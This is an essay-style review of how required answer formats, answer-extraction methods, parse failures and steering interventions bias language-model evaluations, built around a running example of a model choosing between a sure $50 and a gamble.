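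The net loss was about four points, but many more answers changed. Among questions that the models got right in free form, 24% came out wrong when the prompt requested a format. That is roughly 15% of all questions, so about 11% must have gone from wrong to right. Lee and colleagues sampled one answer per question at a temperature of 1, and many of these answers would probably have changed between two free-form runs as well. Still, an evaluator who studies individual flips in the gamble evaluation should keep the format identical in both conditions, even if the format has little effect on the average.

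The loss probably occurs partly because models reason less when they also have to format their answers. The formatted reply was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the typical difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format had shortened or lengthened the reply most. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the change in length caused the errors.

The scoring method also exaggerated the loss from requiring a format. A deterministic program first graded the maths answers and found an average loss of 10.1 points. The loss fell to 6.6 points when a language model instead judged whether two answers were mathematically equivalent, so about a third of the original loss came from grading errors rather than worse reasoning. The program had rejected answers such as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the key was "3,5,7", and it did this more often when the reply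 was in a required format.

Requiring a format barely lowered the scores of the recent closed models. When the format was requested but not enforced, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average than in free form, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 5.2 points lower. Enforcement could still cause large losses in particular cases. When constrained decoding forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its maths score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

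Other work suggests that the 1.6-point loss from enforcement does not generalize. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. But Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and the expected format were the same.

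The figure may also combine two effects, because a grammar determines both where the output stops and which tokens it may contain. Lee (2026) separated these effects in *Repair, Not Improvement* by having small Qwen3 models choose one of ten software tools or reply "None" if none was suitable. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping the reply after one line lowered accuracy on the "None" cases by 20.0 points. Restricting the reply to the list of options then raised it by 19.5. Comparing only free and constrained output would have shown a drop of half a point.

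Most of that recovery came from replies that had previously contained no readable answer. In English, the full constraint made the same model 29.5 points worse at declining and 17 points better at picking the right tool, so it had pushed the model towards choosing a tool, even though "none" was on the list throughout. If the gamble evaluation offered "no preference" as a third option, constrained decoding might make the model choose it less often.

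### Heavy schemas and token limits

Fan argues that formats do harm when a model is close to the limit of what it can do, because formatting and reasoning then compete for the same capacity. A format request usually makes the prompt longer and more detailed, which could itself change the answers. He therefore wrote a prose prompt that asks for the same content as his JSON schema, such as a restatement of the problem, a list of known values and a check of every step, but without any required syntax. On 100 of the hardest competition problems in the MATH dataset, the models scored as follows, averaged over three runs:

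| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku scored 28 points lower in JSON than in prose, but most of this gap reflects replies that were cut off before the model had finished, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the syntax. 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's JSON score rose to 84.0, which is above its prose score at the original limit.

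Fan reports no parse failures, even though half of the replies are incomplete, because his extraction program takes the last number in the text when it can't read the JSON. An unfinished reply therefore still produces an answer, usually a wrong one. Sonnet mostly avoided this because it writes much less. On problems that both models solved, its typical solution took 94 tokens, compared with 665 for Haiku.

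GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for Fan's argument. None of its replies reached the limit, a higher limit barely helped, and it scored 19 points lower in JSON than in prose. But the schema seems to matter more than JSON itself. With a schema containing only a reasoning field and an answer field, GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3, compared with 59.0 for the short prompt in the same batch.

Sonnet's immunity to format effects is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the full schema with Sonnet, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. He attributes the drop to a change on the provider's side, since Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable. But a change that affects only replies with a heavy schema is still a format effect, and an evaluator who ran the test that week would have measured a drop of about 30 points.

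Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, to challenge the claim that a required format doesn't reduce the accuracy of the best closed models. Opus scored 96.2% with the short prompt and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only with the short prompt and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time (p = 0.092). Combining AIME with a set of science questions gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose that combination after seeing the results. JSON may well lower Opus's score by a few points, but this experiment is too small to tell.

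Both papers tested Haiku 4.5 with JSON on competition maths, which makes it possible to see why their results differ:

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 of mixed difficulty | 100 of the hardest level |
| Schema | Reasoning, answer | Seven sections, some nested |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Change in JSON, by request only | +1.1 points | −36.2 points |

Problem difficulty can't explain much of the gap for Haiku. On Fan's hard problems, it scored 90.3 with the two-field schema and 86.0 with the short prompt, so a light schema didn't lower its score there either. The heavy schema made its replies longer, and the low token limit cut them off.

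For other models, the papers agree more than their titles suggest. Older or weaker models tend to lose accuracy, including open-weight models given light schemas and GPT-4o-mini given a heavy one. The papers disagree mainly about frontier models on problems near their limit. Fan's evidence there is the seven AIME problems, while Lee and colleagues have no data because the closed models they tested were small.

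### Formats and choices without a correct answer

Accuracy scores can't show whether a required format changes a model's preferences, but *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) suggests that it might. The paper scores each model's answers in bits, with rarer answers scoring higher, and the average fell from 1.80 in plain chat to 1.58 in JSON. Models that already gave common answers barely changed, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 2.63 to 1.32. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain chat and 64% in JSON.

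Picking a word is very different from choosing between $50 and a gamble, so the size of the shift probably won't carry over, but the direction might. If answering in JSON makes a model more likely to give its most common response, it could also make the model less responsive to a professor's remark. The evaluator would then underestimate the remark's effect in ordinary conversation.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

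If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, the obvious remedy is to separate them. An evaluator who needs the gamble results in JSON could proceed like this:

1. Send the scenario and ask the model to think step by step and state its choice, without mentioning JSON.
2. Save the complete reply.
3. In a new conversation, send only that reply, and ask a model to report the choice it states as "A", "B" or "no clear choice".
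4. Use constrained decoding on this short second output, so that it is always valid JSON.
5. Keep both texts, so that someone can check the conversion.

Lee and colleagues tried a version of this on their open-weight models. It significantly improved accuracy over single-pass formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Constrained decoding seems harmless, or even useful, when used only in the second pass. Nguyen and colleagues found that constraining the second pass raised the accuracy of six Qwen models on the last-letter task by about 3 to 6 points, compared with an unconstrained second pass from the same reasoning.

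A separate thinking phase has much the same effect in one call. The prompt mentions the format from the start, but the model first writes a trace with no required format, then the structured reply. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, at most about 3% of the sentences in the thinking concerned the format. Thinking improved results in 43 of the 72 comparisons but worsened them in 11, so it was the riskier remedy. Current models that always think first probably avoid much of the performance loss measured in these papers with thinking off.

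Fan's version asks for free reasoning followed by JSON in a single reply. It raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for the short prompt. Fan attributes the gain to delaying the JSON, but the JSON in this version also had far fewer fields than his heavy schema, and Haiku did well with a light schema even without the delay.

The second pass can introduce errors. Tam and colleagues found that conversion occasionally changed answers, mostly with Llama 3 8B. Lee and colleagues found a much worse case when Qwen3-8B converted its answers to logic puzzles into LaTeX. With a grammar in the prompt but no examples, accuracy was 36 points lower than for the original free-form answers. Adding examples removed the problem.

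An increase in accuracy after conversion is also a concern. On the science questions, two of the open-weight models scored 7 and 8 points higher after the second pass than in their original answers. Copying an answer can't make it correct, so unless the scoring missed correct answers in the original text, the models must have solved some questions again, which they could do because the second prompt repeated the task. Solving a question again helps in a maths test, but in the gamble evaluation it would mean that the recorded choice came from a second decision that the saved reasoning doesn't explain.

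For the same reason, the second prompt should leave out the scenario and any remark from a professor, since the remark could influence the answer again. If the evaluator is steering the model's activations, she should turn the steering off before the conversion or use a different model for it.

The "no clear choice" option also matters, because a schema that accepts only A and B will record a refusal or an unfinished reply as a preference. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), which tests whether models stick to environmentally sound decisions under pressure, token limits had left about 95% of the replies from two reasoning models unreadable. After the researchers let the models finish and extracted the choice in a separate call, 96% to 100% of each affected model's replies were usable. If that call failed, they asked one follow-up question, though this can produce a new decision instead of recovering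 the original one. They labelled each answer with the method used to recover it.

### From schemas to a one-line tag

A required final line such as "Final answer: B" constrains a model much less than a schema does. The reasoning above it can contain quotation marks, tables or false starts, and the model can ignore the format until it has finished reasoning. Most of the reasons schemas harm reasoning therefore don't apply.

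The published losses don't show how much a tag alone lowers performance, however. Tam and colleagues asked for a line beginning "The final answer is" in their plain-text prompts, and Fan's short prompt included an instruction to end with the final answer, so both studies compared a schema with something close to a tag. Lee and colleagues' free-form baseline had no format requirement, but they didn't test a tag on its own. The best indirect evidence is that Fan's two-field schema barely lowered the performance of Haiku and GPT-4o-mini on hard problems, and a tag should be easier to produce than that schema.

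A tag could still affect the choice because the instruction to end with A or B is in the prompt while the model reasons. The model may then give a reason to prefer one option when it would otherwise have written that the decision depends on how much the person needs the money. This effect comes from the limited set of answers, so it would remain if the evaluator replaced the tag with a second pass that allowed only A or B.

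The evaluator can test this by running the 200 scenarios once with the tag and once with a free ending, then having people read the choice in each reply without seeing the recorded letters. If the two runs differ on about 20 scenarios, as two identical runs did, and the differences don't favour either option, the tag is probably harmless for the baseline. She should then repeat the comparison with the professor's remark in the prompt, in case the tag changes the remark's effect.

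## How answers are extracted from text, and how extraction fails

In the gamble evaluation, the program finds "Final answer:" and takes the letter after it. This method can record a choice that contradicts the reply's reasoning. For example, it would record B if a reply read: "The gamble averages $60, but half the time it pays nothing. A certain $50 is worth more than that risk, so the better choice is A. Final answer: B."

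A person would notice the contradiction. What a program records depends on how it extracts the answer:

| Method | Input | Output | Recorded for this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | The reply | The letter in the first matching phrase, or nothing | B, or A if the program looks for "choice is" first |
| Letter probabilities | The prompt, before any reasoning | The more probable letter | A, if the model gambles with probability 0.45 when it answers directly |
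| Second model | The reply, usually with the question and options | A letter, or "no clear choice" | Usually A or B, occasionally "no clear choice" |

### Pattern matching

Most extraction programs use regular expressions, which describe text patterns. One such pattern matches "Final answer: " followed directly by A or B, and the program returns the letter. It typically fails by missing an answer that a person would see at once, such as "Final answer: the gamble", or a B separated from the colon by the asterisks that mark bold text.

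Tam and colleagues measured how much the extraction method can change a model's score. They extracted answers to grade-school maths problems by searching for "The final answer is" followed directly by digits, then by having Claude 3 Haiku read the same kind of replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.7% with the pattern and 75.5% with Haiku. Llama 3 8B scored 46.9% and 55.7%, so it was 3.2 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the pattern but 19.8 points behind with Haiku.

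Those models are old, but the pattern would fail the same way today. It finds nothing in "The final answer is $460" because of the dollar sign. It reads "The final answer is 1,200" as 1 because it stops at the comma.

Evaluators usually respond by adding patterns. For *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 patterns after looking at a sample of replies. Their program tries them in order and keeps the first match, starting with "Answer:" and a letter and ending with loose patterns such as "is" followed by a capital letter and a space. In the gamble evaluation, that loose pattern would extract B as the answer from "The trouble is B pays nothing half the time", which is an objection to B. Looser patterns miss fewer answers, but they also pick up more letters that aren't answers.

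### Comparing the probabilities of the letters

An evaluator can end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of A and B as the next token instead of reading a reply. Wasson and colleagues used this method for their moral rankings. It always yields a letter, but that letter can differ from the one the model would give in a written reply.

The most probable answer letter at the first token can differ from the answer a model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two in six chat models told to give only a single letter. On MMLU, they differed for 51.4% of questions with Llama 2 7B, 13.2% with Llama 2 70B and 10.2% with a 7B Mistral model. Many replies opened with a word like "Sure", and the probability of "A" at that position is poor evidence of the answer that follows.

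Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, yet the first-token probability method still produced an answer to each one. The method was also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On opinion questions, Llama 2 70B's first token favoured C about 85% of the time when the prompt included a formatting example that happened to contain "Answer: C", compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter.

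*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemma 7B, which usually began its responses by repeating the word "Answer:". Its accuracy was 30.2% when scored by first-token probability and 50.8% when scored by its written answers. Reading the third token instead of the first helped only slightly. For three of the four models tested, the written answers also changed less than the first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options.

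The mismatch was smaller for models that followed instructions well, so a current model told to reply with one character should show much less of it. An evaluator can check this by also generating the replies and comparing them with the probabilities.

Another version of the method appends each candidate answer to the prompt and picks the most probable one. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with having models write their answers. Averaged over 36 open-weight models, accuracy on MMLU was 39.9% with this method, 59.4% when the models wrote only a final line, and 62.0% when they could reason first. Most of the gap between this method and written answers therefore remained even when the models wrote no reasoning.

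### A second model as the reader

A second model can handle phrasing that no one anticipated, such as "I'd take the sure thing," but it has to interpret replies accurately enough. In *My Answer is C*, Mistral 7B without training for this task identified the chosen option in only 35% of replies, compared with 55% for string matching. The model's accuracy rose to 96% after training on 80 labelled replies and to 99% after 1,000.

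When a second model extracts the answer, its typical error is to find a choice where the reply contains none. Molfese and colleagues tested this on xFinder, a pair of models trained specifically to extract answers. They gave the models text that listed the options and said one was correct without indicating which, so the right output was "no valid answer". On one version of this test, the 8-billion-parameter xFinder returned a letter 58.9% of the time. Of those letters, 68.2% were the correct answer to the question, compared with about 25% expected from guessing, so the model had apparently solved the question itself. The 500-million-parameter version returned a letter up to 96.9% of the time, but its letters were correct about as often as chance.

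In the gamble evaluation, an extractor that did this would record its own attitude to risk in the table, and no answer key would expose the error. The evaluator can reduce the danger by telling the extractor only that A means the certain payment and B means the gamble, without giving the amounts or probabilities.

In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) replace the option letters with dashes, ask the model to write out its choice, and use a small model to find the option closest in meaning. Across 13 models, this cut the variance in accuracy between option orderings to about a third on average. In one example, Gemma 3 12B reasons its way to the right answer but picks the wrong letter, and the error disappears when it writes the answer in full. But some option is always the closest, so this method would still count "I would rather not choose" as a choice unless the evaluator sets a minimum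 similarity.

### Agreement with human readers

To compare the methods, Molfese and colleagues gave questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used four prompts and limited replies to 512 tokens. Four PhD students then read 1,000 replies, 250 for each prompt, without seeing the correct answers or the models' names. For each reply, they recorded the intended letter or "no valid answer".

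The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which two readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. These are the kappas multiplied by 100:

| Compared with human labels | Question only | Reasoning, then "Answer: [label]" | "Answer: [label]" only | Five worked examples |
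|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | n/a | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8B | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500M | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

If patterns and people would agree by chance about a quarter of the time, a kappa of 0.843 means they disagreed on roughly (1 − 0.843) × 0.75 ≈ 12% of replies. With the bare answer line, they disagreed on less than 2%. The small difference between the two xFinder models after reasoning means little, because each model contributed only about 31 replies per prompt.

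The choice of extractor even changed whether reasoning seemed to help. This is the average accuracy on all 5,700 questions:

| Extractor | Answer only | Reasoning first | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 57.7 | 57.6 | −0.1 |
| xFinder | 58.0 | 60.3 | +2.3 |

The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the replies with reasoning and 0.6% of the bare answers. Reasoning appeared to lower Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 43.1% to 37.7% when the patterns extracted the answers, but raised it from 43.3% to 43.7% when xFinder extracted them.

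Molfese and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a required format makes answers easier to extract but may hold back reasoning. The gain in the table supports the second half of that claim. But agreement fell from 97.9 to 84.3 when small models had to reason first and then give the answer "exactly as 'Answer: [label]'". That prompt still required a format, so removing the format can't explain the fall. Agreement was higher, at 90.7, when the prompt asked for neither reasoning nor a format.

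The token limit also contributed. Ten of the 250 replies with reasoning ran out of tokens before giving an answer, and none of the replies to the answer-only prompt did. The researchers expect larger models to show similar trends but didn't test any. A current model with room for several thousand tokens would probably reach the final line more often.

### Failure rates by model and task

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues provide newer figures on 15 tasks, with models of up to 70 billion parameters and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Their prompt asks for the same kind of last line as the gamble evaluation, "Final answer: X". These are the percentages of replies in which their pattern found no answer on MMLU, on the graduate science questions of GPQA, and on the competition problems of MATH:

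| Model | MMLU | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.1 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1.6 | 51.1 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 92.1 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 83.0 | 54.1 |

Extraction usually failed less often for larger models, but it failed on 92.1% of the MATH problems for Llama 3 70B and only 18.5% for Llama 3 8B. Testing the parser only on MMLU would not have revealed the failures with Llama 3 70B or OLMo 3 32B, so a parser that works on one task can fail almost completely on another with the same model.

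Failures also occur with models released since then. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reports unreadable answers in 6.0% of multiple-choice replies from Gemma 4 31B, 4.7% from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 4.0% from Qwen3.5 4B.

### Silent errors

Unlike a parse failure, which leaves a gap in the table that the evaluator can count, a silent error is hard to detect because it enters a wrong answer that looks like every other entry.

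Silent errors can be far more common than replies with no readable answer. On multiple-choice tasks, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B's measured accuracy was 23.8 points lower with pattern matching than with labels from a large judge model. Replies with no readable answer accounted for only 0.5 of those points. The rest came from replies where the pattern found something but the comparison with the correct answer went wrong. Their pattern takes everything after "Final answer:", so a likely cause is that a reply such as "B) Paris" did not exactly equal "B". The model fell about 18 places in a ranking of 36.

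The judge's labels seem reliable enough to support this, since people agreed with 97.5% of the 3,212 they checked. The paper also tests a small classifier trained to grade answers. Using it only on the parse failures raised the share of multiple-choice replies graded correctly from 88.8% to 90.5%. Using it on every reply raised the share to 97.7%, so a low parse-failure rate is weak evidence that a parser works.

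The classifier compares each reply with a correct answer, so it can't directly fix extraction errors in a preference evaluation, which has no correct answers. In that setting, the same formatting slip could record the opposite of the model's choice, which is worse than lowering a score. If the evaluator's program computes the gambling rate by counting entries equal to "B", it will treat "B) the gamble" as a decision not to gamble.

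Many programs also create silent errors deliberately, by using a fallback when no pattern matches. Suppose that 16 of the 200 gamble replies stop at the token limit before the final line. If the program leaves them blank, the evaluator can see that 8% of her data is missing. Common fallbacks hide this:

- The last letter mentioned. A reply that argues for A and then stops halfway through "On the other hand, B" becomes a B. The result depends on which option the model happened to be discussing when it ran out of tokens.
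- A random option. Nowak and colleagues describe this as standard in multiple-choice benchmarks. With two options, about 8 of the 16 entries will differ from what the model would have chosen. If the same 16 replies fail in a second run, another 8 or so will appear as flips caused only by the random draw.
- The last sentence. Nowak and colleagues use this themselves, and argue that it beats a random guess because the end of the reasoning may match the answer. They report that their program rarely needs it. In a preference evaluation, the last sentence of an unfinished reply could still describe the option that the model was about to reject.

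Falling back on a random guess does limited harm in a four-option knowledge test, because the guess will be right about a quarter of the time and the evaluator can correct the average. She can't make that correction when the test measures a preference. Fallbacks also make the reported failure rate useless, so Fan's rate of zero meant little.

### Truncated replies, refusals and contradictions

Some replies contain no valid answer to extract. The human readers in Molfese and colleagues' study put 58 of the 1,000 replies in this category, and half of those 58 came from the reasoning prompt. Twenty-three gave conflicting answers, 15 ran out of tokens, 12 were irrelevant or named an answer that wasn't on the list, 6 were refusals, and 2 attached a letter to the wrong option.

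Truncated replies are the easiest to handle. Model interfaces normally report when a reply has hit the token limit, so the program doesn't need to detect truncation from the text. The evaluator can raise the limit and rerun those scenarios in both conditions to keep the comparison fair.

Refusals should have their own category. If a model declines to give financial advice, its response is neither A nor B, and a deployed assistant might well respond the same way. The classifier in *Look at the Text* has separate labels for refusals, "I do not know" and claims that none of the options is correct.

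Contradictory replies are harder, because readers can reasonably disagree about what to record. To test extractors on them, Molfese and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash change the final answer in 1,000 replies while leaving the reasoning unchanged. The larger xFinder model marked only 1.9% as having no valid answer, and the smaller one 0.6%. The paper treats these low rates as a failure. But recording the stated letter is a sensible rule, particularly when that letter determines the decision, as it does if a bank's software acts on it.

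The contradiction matters a lot, however, to a researcher who wants to know why the model gambled. The reply at the start of this section is recorded as B, but its reasoning argues for A. She should keep the recorded letter and flag the reply, so that nobody later cites its reasoning to explain a gamble.

### Checking an extractor by hand

Published checks of answer extractors are often weaker than their headline numbers suggest. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, reports that its extractor is 98% to 99% accurate on a sample of 100 replies. GPT-4o checked the sample and flagged five possible errors. A person then read those five and ten of the others, and found one clear error, among the flagged replies. The model had changed its answer partway through, and the extractor had kept the old one. Only GPT-4o checked the other 85 replies. The person found no clear errors in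 the ten unflagged replies, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about a quarter among the replies GPT-4o passed.

Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract answers, but they had people check GPT-4 Turbo's extractions instead, with 97.7% agreement on 300 replies. The evidence for Haiku is its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo on a separate set of replies (kappa = 0.86).

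*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) uses a more direct design, in which a person reads 100 replies from each of four tests for each of three models and marks whether each answer is correct. This is enough for an accuracy score. But if the model wrote B, the program recorded C and the correct answer was D, the person and the program would both mark the reply wrong, and nobody would notice the misreading. When a test measures a preference, the person has to write down the letter the model chose.

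For the gamble evaluation, a reasonable check would go like this:

1. Give two people the raw replies without the recorded letters. They label each one A, B, no preference, refusal, unfinished or contradictory.
2. Include every parse failure and every reply that a fallback settled, plus a random sample of the rest from each condition.
3. Include both replies behind each of the 50 flips, since those are the ones whose reasoning someone will try to explain.
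4. Report silent errors and parse failures separately, with and without the professor's remark.
5. If the errors lead to new patterns, test those patterns on replies that nobody used to write them.

If the readers find no errors in a random sample of n replies, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A sample of 100 with no errors therefore rules out rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300. The two conditions produce only 400 replies in total, and the flips already account for 100 of those, so the evaluator may as well have people read all 400.

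## How unreadable answers distort the measured effect of an intervention

An intervention can change both the model's choice and whether the program finds a choice in the reply. The professor's remark probably has little effect on readability, but a strong steering vector can garble the text or keep the model from reaching the final line. If the evaluator drops the unreadable replies, she compares different sets of scenarios with and without steering. Part of the measured difference may then come from which replies she dropped.

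### Three estimates from the same replies

Suppose an evaluator runs the 200 gamble scenarios twice on a model more cautious than the one in the running example. On the second run, the evaluator adds a vector for risk-taking to the model's activations.

| | A | B | Unreadable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 147 | 49 | 4 | 200 |
| With steering | 70 | 70 | 60 | 200 |

If she drops the unreadable replies, the effect on the gambling rate is

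70/140 − 49/196 = 50% − 25% = +25 points

This estimate assumes that the unreadable replies in each condition would have favoured B as often as the readable ones did, so 30 of the 60 unreadable replies with steering would have been gambles. That assumption would be reasonable if a network fault had cut off replies at random, but it is much less reasonable when steering caused the failures, because replies may become unreadable mostly in scenarios where the vector pushes against what the model would otherwise write.

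If she counts unreadable replies as "not B", the effect is

70/200 − 49/200 = 35% − 24.5% = +10.5 points

To measure the model's preference this way, we have to assume that all 64 unreadable replies would have been A, but we don't need that assumption to measure how often the system produces a usable B. If a bank's software gambles only when it reads a B, then steering raises the rate of gambles by 10.5 points.

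She can also work out the smallest and largest effects that the missing answers allow. The effect is smallest if the 4 unreadable replies without steering were all gambles and the 60 with steering were all sure payments. It is largest in the opposite case.

- Smallest: 70/200 − (49 + 4)/200 = 35% − 26.5% = +8.5 points
- Largest: (70 + 60)/200 − 49/200 = 65% − 24.5% = +40.5 points

The interval is 32 points wide, the sum of the 2% of replies that were unreadable without steering and the 30% with it. These worst-case bounds assume only that each unreadable reply stands for a choice of A or B. If a reply is incoherent, there may be no choice behind it, and the most accurate description is the table's own counts, which show 77 fewer A's, 21 more B's and 56 more unreadable replies with steering.

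The bounds don't account for sampling error. If she treats the two runs as independent, the lower bound of 8.5 points has a standard error of about 4.6, so it is less than two standard errors above zero.

Dropping unreadable replies can also create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose the model chooses B, the gamble, in the same 50 of 200 scenarios with or without the vector, but steering makes 100 of the 150 A replies unreadable. Half of the remaining replies choose B, so the measured effect is again +25 points, although no decision changed. The bounds run from 0 to +50 points, which includes the true effect of 0.

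Keeping only the scenarios with readable answers in both runs fixes the problem in that example, because each scenario always gets the same choice. It can fail when the model samples its answers. If every scenario has a 25% chance of B in each run, and steering garbles two thirds of the A replies, B will make up about 50% of the answers in the remaining scenarios with steering and 25% without.

### Parse failures at high steering strengths

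Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, steered five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. On examples that a model had answered correctly, they added a vector at every token after the prompt to push the model towards the opposite answer. They raised the vector's strength, α, from 0 to 20 in steps of 2.

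Parse failures became more common at high steering strengths. The researchers stopped raising the strength, α, once every reply failed to parse, and this ended most of their sweeps early. They suggest that strong steering pushes the activations outside the range in which the model works normally.

Cox and colleagues left out any setting with fewer than 20 readable replies, which removes the noisiest estimates but still allows a lot of missing data. Each task had 500 test examples, so a group of correctly answered examples with the same original answer probably contained around 200. If only 20 of those 200 replies were readable and all 20 flipped, the true flip rate could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The paper's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty because they cover only sampling error. However, the paper plots the parse-failure rate next to the flip rate for each intervention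 strength, so readers can see which results are based on a small share of the replies.

Another option is to score unreadable replies as wrong, as Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) did in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into a change to the model's activations. Accuracy on 171 MMLU questions fell from 64.1% to 46.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 85.5% to 73.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

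Those drops combine wrong answers with missing ones. When Auto Steer made the smaller model more "educational", its accuracy was 24.7%, about what guessing would give with four options. But a model would also score about 25% if half its replies had no answer and half of the rest were correct. Counting missing answers as wrong makes sense for someone deciding whether to deploy the steered model, because they need usable answers. But it doesn't show whether steering damaged the model's knowledge or only its ability to report an answer. Sprejer and colleagues note that missing answers tended to occur in incoherent text, which suggests that steering often damaged more than the answer format.

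### Why a random direction and a repeated run are both needed

A vector can also change answers without making the model favour any option. If steering disrupts the reasoning so badly that the model picks A or B at random, half of its answers will differ from before. With p for the share of scenarios in which it originally chose B,

P(flip) = p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

Cox and colleagues tested for this by adding a random vector to each example, orthogonal to the steering vector, equal in length and applied at the same strengths. The random vectors flipped a considerable share of answers, and the flip rate generally levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The steering vector flipped more answers in every case. The gap was widest for the larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors affected them less.

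The researchers steered with the intended vector only on examples the model had answered correctly, but tested random vectors on 50 examples regardless of whether the model had answered them correctly. The model was probably less sure of the examples it got wrong, and those answers may flip more easily. If so, the comparison slightly understates the intended vector's advantage.

In the gamble example, 70 of the 140 readable replies with steering were B, the same 50% that guessing would produce. The 25-point increase is therefore no evidence that the vector made the model favor risk. To distinguish risk-taking from guessing, the evaluator can check the scenarios where the model originally chose B. A vector that increases risk-taking should leave most of those choices unchanged, while guessing would turn about half of them into A. She can also reverse the vector's sign, which should lower the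 gambling rate if the vector represents risk-taking but would raise it towards 50% if the model is guessing.

A repeated run without steering measures only the flips that come from random sampling. Suppose that, among readable replies, the evaluator finds these flip rates relative to the first unsteered run:

| Second run | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 10% |
| Random vector of equal length | 30% |
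| Risk-taking vector | 45% |

If she had only the repeated run, she would attribute 35 points of the flip rate to risk-taking, even though a random vector accounts for 20 of them. If she had only the random vector, she could not tell whether its 30% flip rate came from the model's existing instability or from damage done by the perturbation. She would need more samples per scenario to deal with instability, but a smaller α to reduce damage. Subtracting the flip rates separates these effects only approximately, because the same answer can flip for more than one reason.

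Two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, particularly if the model is robust to arbitrary directions. The evaluator should compare parse rates for the two vectors, and a vector for an unrelated concept, such as cooking, would be a useful third control. Cox and colleagues found that few decisions flipped with either kind of vector in gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, and that the intended vector had almost no advantage.

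### Formatting gains after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can distort a comparison in the opposite direction by making answers easier to extract. Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards a model for correct answers to problems, mostly in mathematics and code. The program must extract an answer before checking it, so training also rewards the model for writing the answer where the program can extract it.

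Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Lyu (2026) recounts in *Same Answer, New Box* that rewarding the model only for using the LaTeX command that boxes a final answer raised the score by 13.8 points.

In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most had underreported how well the model did before training, which made the gains from training look larger. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the original model when properly evaluated. They list answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature and token limits among the likely causes of the underreporting.

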